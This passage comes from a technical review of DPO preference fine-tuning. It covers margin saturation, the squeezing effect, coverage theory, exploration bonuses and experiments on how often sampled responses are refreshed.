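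At 7 billion parameters, the average rose from 56.6% to 59.0%, but about three-quarters of that gain came from two competition tests with 30 and 40 problems. The experiments also used a different loss, noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), which raises or lowers each response's probability separately instead of comparing the two. They support the idea that a policy benefits from different pairs at different times, but they don't show how much of the same benefit new responses would bring.

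Saturation is also reversible, because resetting the reference model to the current policy returns every margin to zero. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of DPO in successive stages, interprets a zero margin as no change relative to the reference, so the policy may still prefer one response to the other. Even a well-learned pair returns to a weight of 0.5, and training starts widening the gap between its responses again.

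In the four-response example, C is 5.5 times as likely as D at k = 2. After a reset, widening their gap by another 2 nats would make C 41 times as likely as D. Together they account for only 5% of the policy's output, so there is little to gain from separating them further. The reset also gives every pair the same score, which erases the information SAGE relies on.

Training again on a pair the policy has already learned is worthwhile if the policy has since forgotten it. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* checks for this by measuring the difference between the policy's average per-token log-probabilities for the two responses, before and after a later stage of training. If the difference shrinks, the later training has undone some of the earlier learning. The calculation leaves out the reference model, so resetting that model doesn't affect the result.

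### Squeezing

Lowering the probability of one response has to raise the probability of at least one other. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that when the rejected response is already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to whatever was already most likely. Other responses can lose probability along with the rejected one. They call this the *squeezing effect*.

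The effect comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores, or *logits*, into probabilities. If z_j is the logit of response j, then π_j is exp(z_j) divided by the sum of exp(z_i) over all responses. The gradient of D's log-probability with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_D}{\partial z_j}=\begin{cases}1-\pi_D & \text{if } j=D\\[2pt] -\pi_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

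One step of size 1 against this gradient lowers D's logit by 1 − π_D and raises every other response's logit by that response's probability. From the starting policy, the logits of A, B and C rise by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and D's falls by 0.60. At k = 2, the logits of A, B and C rise by 0.75, 0.20 and 0.04, and D's falls by 0.99. Applying the softmax to the updated logits gives the new probabilities.

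| | Start | After lowering D | k = 2 | After lowering D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.041 | 0.023 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.0074 | 0.0015 |

An update from the starting policy takes probability from D and spreads it among the other three responses. At k = 2, D's probability is only 0.006, but A gains 0.095. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which the update did not target.

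A short calculation shows who gains in general. The step multiplies the probability of each response other than D by exp(π_j)/Z, where Z is the factor that makes the new probabilities sum to one. A response therefore gains only if π_j is greater than log Z. From the starting policy, log Z is −0.02, so all three gain. At k = 2 it is 0.63, and only A is above it. For very small steps, the condition becomes

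$$\pi_j>\sum_i\pi_i^2-\pi_D$$

The threshold is higher when the policy concentrates on a few responses, because the sum of squares is then large, and higher still when π_D is small, because less is subtracted. These are two of the trends that Ren and Sutherland describe: squeezing is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the rejected response is less likely. A policy that improves while still training on its early failures tends to become more peaked and to make those failures less likely.

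Squeezing can be beneficial. In this example it raises the average reward from 2.69 to 2.82, because the likeliest response is also the best one, though it reduces variety, since B was a reasonable answer too. Squeezing can lower the average reward when the likeliest response is mediocre. If the k = 2 probabilities stay the same but the rewards of A and C are swapped, so that the likeliest response has a reward of 1 and a rare one has a reward of 3, the same step lowers the average from 1.28 to 1.18. In a language model the likeliest response may be a habitual phrase, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing could explain why models sometimes repeat themselves after preference training.

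### Adding the chosen response

DPO also pushes up the chosen response in the same update, which exactly cancels the squeeze in the four-response policy. The gradients for the chosen and rejected responses contain the same −π_j terms, so subtracting one from the other leaves only an upward push on the chosen logit and an equal downward push on the rejected logit. A language model chooses many tokens in sequence, however, and the cancellation applies only where the two responses share the same preceding text. Once they diverge, the model predicts the rest of the rejected response from a different context, where the downward push has no matching upward push and squeezing can occur. Ren and Sutherland note that parameters shared between the contexts complicate this account.

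Even with perfect cancellation, training on an old pair can lower the average reward. At the start, a unit step on a C–D pair, which raises C's logit by 1 and lowers D's by 1, increases the average reward from 1.00 to 1.20. At k = 2, the same step lowers it from 2.69 to 2.59, even though the pair's label is still correct. C is better than D but worse than what the policy now usually writes, and most of the probability C gains comes from A and B. A unit step on a fresh A–B pair at k = 2 would raise the average to 2.92.

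The downward push on D's own logit grows only from 0.60 to 0.99 between the start and k = 2, though some accounts describe the push as growing without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) differentiates the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability, π, and obtains a factor of 1/π, which becomes very large as π approaches zero. Yan and colleagues find a similar imbalance. But training changes parameters and logits, and the softmax contributes a factor of π that cancels the 1/π. Yan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for single tokens, where the gradients from the two responses have comparable sizes.

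How often the policy is trained on a response matters more. At the start, D is the rejected response in 48% of draws. At k = 2, fresh sampling would produce it in only 1.5%, so training would rarely lower its probability again. With a fixed dataset, the rate stays at 48%. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a related formula for training that lowers an error's probability directly. The push on each alternative is proportional to the error's probability multiplied by the alternative's, so rare errors have little effect. DPO lowers the error's log probability instead, which removes the error's probability from that product.

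DPO's weight shrinks on pairs that the policy has learned, but this saturation does not reliably prevent squeezing, because the weight depends on how far the gap has moved from the reference model and not on how unlikely the rejected response is. At k = 2, D has a probability of 0.7%, yet the pair still has a weight of 0.45 at β = 0.1. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, also attributes squeezing to easy rejected responses, for which the loss is small but the weight has not fallen enough to suppress the gradient. Resetting the reference model makes this worse, since it restores the weight without making the rejected response any likelier.

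### When both responses become less likely

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 pairs from each of the public datasets Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of text, including the original responses, rephrasings that the models never trained on, unrelated answers and random sentences.

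Almost everything they tracked became less likely during DPO, including the chosen responses. To find where the probability went, they took the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the chosen responses themselves only from about −130 to −90. Each of the most likely tokens was predicted from the chosen text before it, not from the previous most likely tokens, so together they don't form a response that the model would write. But their rise shows that the model's predictions had become much more concentrated.

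These pairs came from other models and from people, so the rejected responses were unlikely from the start. The experiment shows that squeezing happens with off-policy data, but it does not show that a policy's own responses become unlikely enough with age to cause it. The experiment also ran for eight passes, which is a lot of training. When Yan and colleagues trained for a single pass, the larger model's chosen responses lost probability only when the policy had generated both responses, and the drop was just 0.003 nats per token.

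Other explanations may account for part of the fall. Cho and colleagues show that driving the rejected response's probability to zero can minimise the DPO loss whatever happens to the chosen one. Yan and colleagues point out that two answers to the same prompt often share words and patterns, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's. In their small simulation, with four prompts and ten responses each, the chosen responses became more likely at first and then declined, while responses outside the dataset gained probability. The decline was mild when both responses started with a probability of 0.12, representing on-policy data, and worse when one or both started at 0.02.

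The probability of a chosen response can fall even as the policy improves. In the four-response example, C is chosen in every C–D pair, but its probability drops from 0.30 to 0.04. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) makes this point about open-ended writing, where a policy may have to move away from both stored responses to find a better one. Mathematics and programming are different because the chosen response is often a correct solution that the model should keep producing.

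### Damping the push on unlikely responses

If the problem lies in pushing down responses that are already rare, the developer could weaken that push. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate g between 0 and 1:

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-g\,\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right],\qquad g=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[s-\tau]\big)$$

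In the simpler version, s is q, the per-token average probability of the rejected response under the current policy. With the default settings of τ = 0.10 and α = 50, the gate is 0.92 when a typical token has probability 0.15, and 0.08 when it has probability 0.05. A second version uses the rejected response's least likely tokens instead of an average. Both versions leave ordinary rejected responses almost untouched and need no new samples.

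The gate also delays saturation. The rejected response's log-ratio is usually negative, so shrinking it toward zero reduces the margin. The smaller margin keeps the pair's weight higher, which lets the chosen response's probability continue to rise.

Mouiche and Bahi tested four models with about 410 million to 7 billion parameters on the same two public datasets, training for five or six passes. The table gives changes in log-probability for the smallest model, Pythia-410M, on Anthropic-HH.

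| Method | Chosen response | Unrelated responses | Chosen–rejected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| Gate using the average token | +1.17 | −1.42 | +8.48 |
| Gate using the least likely tokens | +1.30 | −3.86 | +8.90 |

Ordinary DPO produced the larger gap between chosen and rejected responses, which is what it trains for, but it made the chosen response and unrelated text less likely. With the gate, the chosen response became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The drop under ordinary DPO varied considerably between models. On Anthropic-HH, the chosen response lost 6.24 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in the similarly sized LLaMA-7B, which left the gate almost nothing to correct there.

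The evidence that damping improves the responses themselves is weaker. Language-model judges preferred the gated models in 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts. With so few prompts, a single win rate could easily be off by nine points, and the 32 results are not independent because the comparisons reused the same prompts.

Ren and Sutherland had proposed fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to one trained without this extra step 69% of the time, and Claude preferred it 60% of the time. Mouiche and Bahi tried the method on Pythia-410M and found that unrelated responses fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55, but it didn't help the chosen response, which fell by 12.20.

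*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) changes the optimiser instead of the loss. It finds that pushing down a rejected response's probability makes errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most steeply. Before each update, the method shifts the model's output layer slightly in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. Training takes 2–3% longer. On Reddit summaries, the method raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against its fine-tuned starting point from 84.2% to 89.6%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 19.0% to 23.1%.

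Luo and colleagues also ran a safety test in which the model being trained, Gemma-2B-IT, wrote the pairs itself. It refused 80.5% of harmful requests in the training set before DPO and 77.0% afterwards. With the modified optimiser, it refused 81.4%. On separate test requests, DPO reduced refusals from 47 of 65 (72.3%) to 46 (70.8%). That drop alone would mean little, but the training result suggests that DPO can suppress good responses even when the pairs come from the model itself. Sampling new pairs therefore does not necessarily prevent squeezing, though old pairs may make it worse. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis of downward pushes to GRPO, which compares several newly sampled responses to each prompt.

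### What an old pair can still teach

The four-response policy has a separate logit for each response, so training on C and D changes only those two logits. A language model uses the same parameters for everything it writes. If C is better than D because it answers the question directly, training on the pair may make the model more direct in general, including in responses it writes often. If so, a pair can stay useful long after the model has stopped producing either of its responses.

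To add this to the example, suppose that A is better than B for the same reason that C is better than D, and that an update on the old pair carries over to A and B at half strength. The unit step now raises A's logit by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5, in addition to its effects on C and D. At k = 2, the average reward rises from 2.69 to 2.76 instead of falling to 2.59. If B instead shares the feature that distinguishes C from D, the average falls to 2.37.

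Ren and Sutherland found that training on one response also changes the probability of similar responses. In their analysis, this effect is, to a first approximation, the push on the trained response multiplied by the similarity between the two responses' gradients, adjusted for the softmax. When they trained on a pair, rephrasings of the rejected response lost probability faster than rephrasings of the chosen one, although the model had been trained on neither set of rephrasings.

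The features that make responses similar to a model may not be the ones the judge cared about. In the same experiments, the models treated all text written by ChatGPT as closely related, regardless of its meaning. Supervised fine-tuning on the answer to one question also made that answer more likely as a reply to unrelated questions. An old pair might therefore teach a preference for one style over another when the judge was rewarding accuracy.

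*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of raising the probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones in DPO. On text similar to the training data, most of the effect came from raising the chosen responses, and lowering the rejected ones had no clear effect on the final model. On unfamiliar text, lowering the rejected responses affected the outcome, but only later in training. The paper suggests this may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. If so, a rejected response can be worth keeping even when the policy no longer generates anything like it.

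Sharing parameters also makes the mix of pairs more important, because the model may have to fit some comparisons less well to fit others better, whereas separate logits would let it fit each one independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses in which DPO learns the desired preference, the opposite one or nothing at all, depending on how often each comparison appears, even though all the labels follow the same underlying rewards. A fixed dataset keeps the proportions of the policy that generated it. In the four-response example, C–D comparisons would therefore keep six times the influence of A–B comparisons, even after the choice between A and B had come to matter most.

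## Why fresh responses can teach what an old dataset cannot

A fixed dataset contains many examples of what the starting model tended to write and few of what a better model would write. Researchers measure this mismatch with *coverage*, which compares how often the target policy and the sampling model give each response. Several theoretical results use coverage to explain when fresh samples help and by how much.

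### Coverage

Let μ be the sampling model's distribution and π* the policy that training should reach. The coverage coefficient is the smallest number C for which

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C\qquad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are identical, and larger values mean worse coverage.

In the four-response example, suppose the target is the k = 2 policy, which gives response A a probability of 0.749. The starting policy gives A only 0.10, so data from it have a coefficient of about 7.5. The k = 1 policy gives A 0.427, which lowers the coefficient to about 1.75. Resampling at k = 1 would put A in 67% of pairs instead of 19%.

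The coefficient limits how much an error can grow between the training data and the target policy. If e(y) is the squared error in the reward that the policy has learned for response y, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[e(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y)\right]\le C\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[e(y)]$$

Suppose the average squared error on the starting policy's responses is 0.01, and all of it comes from A. The target policy gives A 7.5 times as often, so the average error on its responses is 0.075. If the average error were instead 0.01 on responses from the k = 1 policy, it could be at most 0.0175 on the target policy's responses. Collecting more pairs from the starting policy would leave C at 7.5 but reduce the error that C multiplies, so a large enough old dataset can make up for poor coverage.

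### What offline DPO requires

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline methods such as DPO need stronger coverage than reinforcement learning that samples from the current policy. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards and that the reference model generated the responses in each pair. They also assume that the learned reward, which in DPO is the policy's scaled log-ratio, has a small average squared error, ε, over the reference model's responses.

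The coverage condition has two versions. *Global coverage* requires π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) to stay below a constant C_glo for every policy π. *Local coverage* requires the ratio to stay below a constant C_loc only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Global coverage is a very strong requirement. If a policy could learn to give one response every time, C_glo must be at least 1 divided by that response's probability under the reference model. In the four-response example, C_glo is 10. In Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the policy's own answers had an average log-probability of about −0.36 nats per token, so a 200-token answer would have a probability of about e⁻⁷² and C_glo would exceed 10³¹.

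Song and colleagues bound how far each method falls short of the best possible value of the KL-penalised objective:

| Method | Coverage needed | Shortfall at most proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Global | C_glo √ε |
| Reinforcement learning with online samples | Local | C_loc √ε |

If global coverage fails, DPO has no guarantee. The proof uses three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and a reference model that never gives y₃. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are equally good and the reference model gives each half the time. A policy can lower both of their log-ratios by the same amount without changing the DPO loss, and the lost probability goes to y₃. At β = 0.1, understating both rewards by just 0.01 moves 9.5% of the policy's output to a response that no judge has seen. The KL penalty is then infinite, because the reference model gives y₃ zero probability.

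The counterexample is extreme, since a language model's softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. The proof also shows only that such a policy fits the data, not that training would produce it. Still, DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely.

Reinforcement learning estimates the KL penalty from the policy's own responses, so a policy that moves towards y₃ starts to sample y₃ and incurs the penalty. The best policy for the learned reward scores at least as well on the objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. If learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the policy can gain at most 2R′ in reward, so its KL divergence can't exceed 2R′/β. Coverage therefore matters only for policies within that distance of the reference model. This guarantee can be weak. At R′ = 1 and β = 0.1 the limit is 20 nats, and even a modest KL divergence allows very large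 probability ratios for individual responses.

The online samples in this theorem have no preference labels, because the reward model learns only from the fixed pairs. The result therefore supports sampling from the current policy but doesn't directly address refreshing the pairs. Song and colleagues applied the idea in HyPO, which runs DPO on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own unlabelled responses. Fresh responses can evidently help even without labels, since HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate on Reddit summaries from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49.

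### How each batch improves the next

Batch sampling does collect new labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analysed how its coverage changes during training. In the version studied, the developer trains on only the newest n pairs in each round until the DPO loss reaches its minimum, and keeps the initial policy as the reference model throughout.

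A policy closer to the target covers it better, so the same number of pairs sampled from it gives a more accurate update. That update brings the next policy closer still. Kim and colleagues call this the *coverage improvement principle*.

They prove it for a simplified policy with d adjustable parameters, θ:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big)$$

Here π₀ is the starting policy and φ is a fixed list of d features of the prompt and response. Coverage in this setting compares how much the features vary under the target and under the sampling policy, so it can be far better than the ratio of response probabilities suggests. C(r) is the worst coefficient of any policy whose parameters lie within distance r of the target's, and it never exceeds e²ʳ. If r_k is the distance before a round, the distance afterwards satisfies

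$$r_{k+1}^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{a\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

where a stands for constants and logarithmic factors.

The table shows this bound round by round, starting from a distance of 2, with C(r) = e²ʳ and a batch size that halves the distance in the first round.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 54.6 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 2.1 | 0.20 |
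| 4 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0.16 |

Progress stops near 0.16 because each batch contains a limited number of noisy labels. If the starting policy had generated all five batches, the same formula would give a distance of 0.45, and it would take about 39 such batches to reach 0.16. With batches a quarter as large, however, the bound would still be 2 after the first round and would never improve.

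The theorem applies when the batch size exceeds the starting coverage, C(R), times constants and logarithmic factors, where R is the largest distance allowed at the start. After K rounds, the squared distance is then at most the larger of two terms. The first reflects label noise and is roughly proportional to 1/n. The second, R²η²ᴷ, shrinks geometrically with each round because η is between 0 and 1. The theorem also assumes that some setting of θ gives the target policy exactly, that the labels follow the true preferences, that the target policy's responses vary along every feature direction, and that coverage worsens smoothly with distance.

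In the worst case, any offline method that learns from the starting policy's pairs needs on the order of C(R)/ε² of them to reach a distance of ε. On-policy DPO needs about R²/ε² or C(R) ln(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C(R) = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the offline method needs 100,000 pairs and on-policy DPO needs about 3,900. The difference is large because poor coverage increases the number of pairs offline learning needs to reach full precision, but increases only the number on-policy learning needs to get within range of the target. If the starting policy already covers the target well, on-policy learning reduces the number of pairs only slightly.

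With 100 features, the ignored constants include a factor of at least 28 million in the batch-size condition, so the theorem describes how the error scales but can't be used to calculate how many pairs to collect. Kim and colleagues' own chat experiment also favored fresh responses. Three rounds of on-policy DPO reached a win rate of 45.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended requests, against 41.3% for three passes over a fixed dataset.

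The theorem doesn't require fresh responses at every update. In each round, the policy trains on one batch until it fits that batch completely, so the later updates use responses from an older policy, but the error still shrinks geometrically. Dividing a fixed budget into ever smaller batches would eventually violate the batch-size condition. Online DPO takes a single small step on each mini-batch instead of fitting it completely, so the theorem neither supports nor rules out a sync interval of one.

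A further result suggests that batches needn't all be the same size. If coverage worsens quickly enough with distance, the developer can start with a large batch to overcome poor coverage, use smaller ones next, and finish with another large one to average out label noise.

Keeping the original reference model also matters. Kim and colleagues point out that if the developer resets it every round and finds the exact solution, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. In the four-response example, two rounds that each move the policy by k = 1 end at k = 2, and further rounds would concentrate it on A alone. In their experiments, REBEL, a related method that resets its reference, peaked in the third of five rounds and then declined by about one point.

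### Where the good responses lie

If fresh responses are valuable because of coverage, they should help most when the starting model rarely gives good ones. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested this in a toy problem where each response was a sequence of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100. One reward favoured tokens that the starting model rarely chose, and another favoured tokens it chose often. For the same total number of samples, the model learned faster from smaller, more frequent batches under both rewards. Large, stale batches did much less harm when the starting model already favoured the rewarded tokens.

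The same pattern appeared in experiments with language models and rewards based on length. Each PPO update used 64 responses, and the researchers generated 64, 128, 192 or 256 at a time, so the model produced a new batch every one to four updates. When the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the starting model seldom wrote, fresher samples gave better results. When it favoured responses of average length, the interval between batches made little difference. Similarly, on-policy DPO was better than offline DPO at producing short responses, but all the methods did about equally well at producing average-length ones.

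Tajwar and colleagues also made the preference data less typical of the starting model by truncating 95% of the responses to much shorter lengths. Fresh sampling then had a larger advantage, even though the data now contained many of the short responses that the reward favoured. The policy's probabilities still had to shift a lot for it to produce them.

In these language-model experiments, a reward model trained on the fixed preference data scored the fresh responses, so the online methods used no additional human judgements. Their advantage came from applying old preferences to new text, which works only to the extent that the reward model generalizes to the new responses.

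Old samples also harmed some algorithms more than others. PPO performed about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because it limits updates on responses whose probability has changed too much. A simpler method, which trained only on the best of several responses, improved with two passes but got worse with many.

### Responses the model almost never writes

Fresh sampling can't provide information about a response that never appears in the samples. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of one in a million. Ten thousand pairs contain 20,000 responses, so the chance that it appears at all is about 2%. Until it does, the judge can't choose it, and a slightly updated policy is hardly more likely to generate it.

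Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved a formal version of this limit using a problem with just two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a starting policy from which online DPO may fail to get close to the best policy for as many as

$$T=\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, with one new pair in each. The probability of this failure doesn't shrink as β gets smaller. The formula gives about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. A smaller β makes the problem worse because a weaker KL penalty lets the best policy lie further from the starting one, so the best response can be one that the starting policy almost never gives. Batch sampling and offline DPO have the same limit. Kim and colleagues' batch-size condition reflects it too, since the first batch must be large enough to contain useful comparisons despite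 poor coverage.

The two responses in this proof share no features, so the policy can learn about the rare one only by sampling it. A language model may do better by generalising. Song and colleagues give an example with shared features where DPO can make the best response more likely even though it is missing from the dataset, while making both responses in the training pairs less likely. They warn that without shared features, DPO can instead make a poor response more likely.

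### Exploration bonuses and samplers

An *exploration bonus* encourages the policy to try responses it would otherwise rarely sample. Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),\qquad \tilde y_i\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_i)$$

Lowering this term makes the reference model's typical responses less likely and leaves more probability for others. The number α sets the strength of this effect.

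XPO takes one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference model, because taking both from the current policy can stop exploration when β is small. The number of pairs XPO needs depends on the coverage of the best possible sampling distribution rather than the coverage of the reference model. In the four-response example, if every policy is possible, the best distribution samples all four responses equally, which gives a coverage coefficient of 4 instead of 10.

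*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) identifies a flaw in the theory behind some exploration bonuses. With the usual KL penalty, the bonus as formulated leads to the same policies as training without the bonus. With several other penalties, it favours responses that the reference model already gives often. Working implementations avoid the problem through approximations that the theory didn't account for.

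The corrected bonus raised one model's chat win rate from 78.4% to as much as 81.0%, and another's from 73.1% to 75.0%. It helped more on mathematics when training used only problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. The average share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, across three test sets, rose from 56.9% to as much as 62.8%. This fits the theory, since exploration should matter most when good responses are rare. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes another bonus for online DPO, which is data-dependent.

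A developer can also change which responses the judge compares. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, studied this choice for a policy with a separate logit for each response and exact gradients. Comparing responses chosen uniformly at random reduces the error to at most 0.588ᵀ after T updates. Mixing in pairs whose implied rewards under the policy differ greatly changes the bound to 0.611 raised to the power 2ᵀ − 1. After five updates, the two bounds are 0.07 and about 0.0000002. The sigmoid is flatter when rewards are far apart, so those pairs give a weaker correction for the same error, and sampling them more often compensates.

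The gains with real language models were much smaller. After three rounds on a safety dataset, a practical version of the mixed sampler had a win rate of 80.7%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary on-policy DPO. On a second dataset the rates were 84.4% and 83.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the win rates may overstate the improvement people would notice.

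Kim and colleagues propose replacing half of the on-policy samples with prompts and responses from a fixed distribution, designed before training to cover every feature direction. In their simplified setting, training then no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage and reaches the target accuracy in two rounds. Designing that distribution requires knowing the features and solving a separate optimisation problem for every prompt.

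## Experiments that vary how often responses are refreshed

Coverage theory explains why fresh responses can help, but not how many updates a developer should wait between refreshes. In 2024, Guo and colleagues compared only the two extremes, a fixed dataset and fresh responses at every update, so their result didn't show whether an intermediate interval would be enough. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this directly by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, on mathematics problems and everyday requests, with sync intervals ranging from one update to infinity (no refreshes).

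### Mathematics and everyday requests

For mathematics, each update used 64 problems from a pool of about 257,000. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of test problems.

| Sync interval | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
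| 1 update (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |

Refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing at every update. AMC23 is too noisy to rank the schedules, with standard errors of around five points, but on the other two tests every refreshed run beat offline training by 2.9 to 5.2 points. The standard errors come from sampling 50 solutions to each problem, so they don't include random variation between training runs with the same settings. The model still learned from old responses, since offline DPO achieved more than half of the total improvement on Math500.

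The refreshed mathematics runs also updated the reference model along with the sampling model, whereas the offline run kept the starting model as its reference throughout. The gap between them therefore reflects the combined effect of fresher responses and a changing reference model.

The gap was much larger on everyday requests, where all the DPO runs kept the same fixed reference model. The table shows how often two versions of GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to a baseline model's. The AlpacaEval scores include a correction for answer length.

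| Sync interval | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| 1 update (online) | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

If Q(s) is the score at interval s, the share of the offline–online gap that a schedule closes is

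$$\frac{Q(s)-Q(\infty)}{Q(1)-Q(\infty)}$$

At s = 10 the share is between 93% and 97% in the first three columns but only 39% in the last, where the score of 43.0 is well below the online run's 50.4. At s = 5 it is between 82% and 103% in all four columns. Which of the two settings is better depends on the judge, so the safest reading is that both come close to online training, though s = 10 falls well short on one measure.

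The choice of loss mattered less than whether the responses were old or new. GRPO, which also sampled at every update, scored 58.1% on Math500 and 75.2% in the first AlpacaEval column. These scores were much closer to those of online DPO than to those of offline DPO.

These chat results give little evidence about rare refreshes. A run of 1,500 updates at s = 10 refreshes the sampling model about 150 times, and its responses have a mean age of 4.5 updates. In the offline run, the mean age is about 750 updates. Quality must start to drop somewhere between those two ages, but the only setting Lanchantin and colleagues tried in that range, s = 100, was too unstable to use.

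### Age or repetition

The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts. With 32 prompts per update, 1,500 updates make about 47 passes through them. A pass takes longer than either refresh interval, so the model in the refreshed runs trained on new responses each time a prompt recurred. If the offline run stored one pair per prompt, it trained on the same 1,000 comparisons about 47 times.

Lanchantin and colleagues don't specify whether their offline run reused stored pairs or kept sampling new responses from a frozen model. They describe offline training as generating the responses beforehand, which suggests stored pairs. But they measured the variety of the sampled responses throughout the offline mathematics run, and explain that the measurement could miss changes because the current model hadn't written those responses. That would fit a frozen model that kept generating new text. Repetition could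 explain part of the 30-point deficit on AlpacaEval if the pairs were stored, but with a frozen model the deficit would come only from the age of the model that wrote the responses.

This is less of a problem in the mathematics runs, because one pass through the pool takes about 4,000 updates. But the reference model also changes in those runs, so neither task isolates the effect of response age.

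Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, discovered by accident that training repeatedly on the same responses can make reward collapse. Pan was testing reinforcement-learning methods on school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and used a queue to supply the policy with responses that were 32 updates old. The queue began empty, so the policy trained on its first batch of 48 responses for 33 updates in a row. One of the methods was truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling model, up to a limit of 2. Reward fell to zero in all four runs of this method, some time after update 50.

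Pan then filled the queue before training began, so that every update used a new batch but the ages followed the same schedule as before. The collapse disappeared, with reward near the end of training at 0.70 in both runs and 67–68% of the test problems solved. The harm had come from reusing one batch, not from stale data. A different loss, which ignores the sampling model's probabilities, did about equally well with either queue, so the damage also depends on the loss.

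A little repetition can even help. Noukhovitch and colleagues made two or three updates on each small batch instead of one. Their two smaller models reached higher win rates from the same number of samples, but drifted further from the starting model. This evidence doesn't show how 47 passes affect DPO, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole chat gap to the age of the responses.

### When training became unstable

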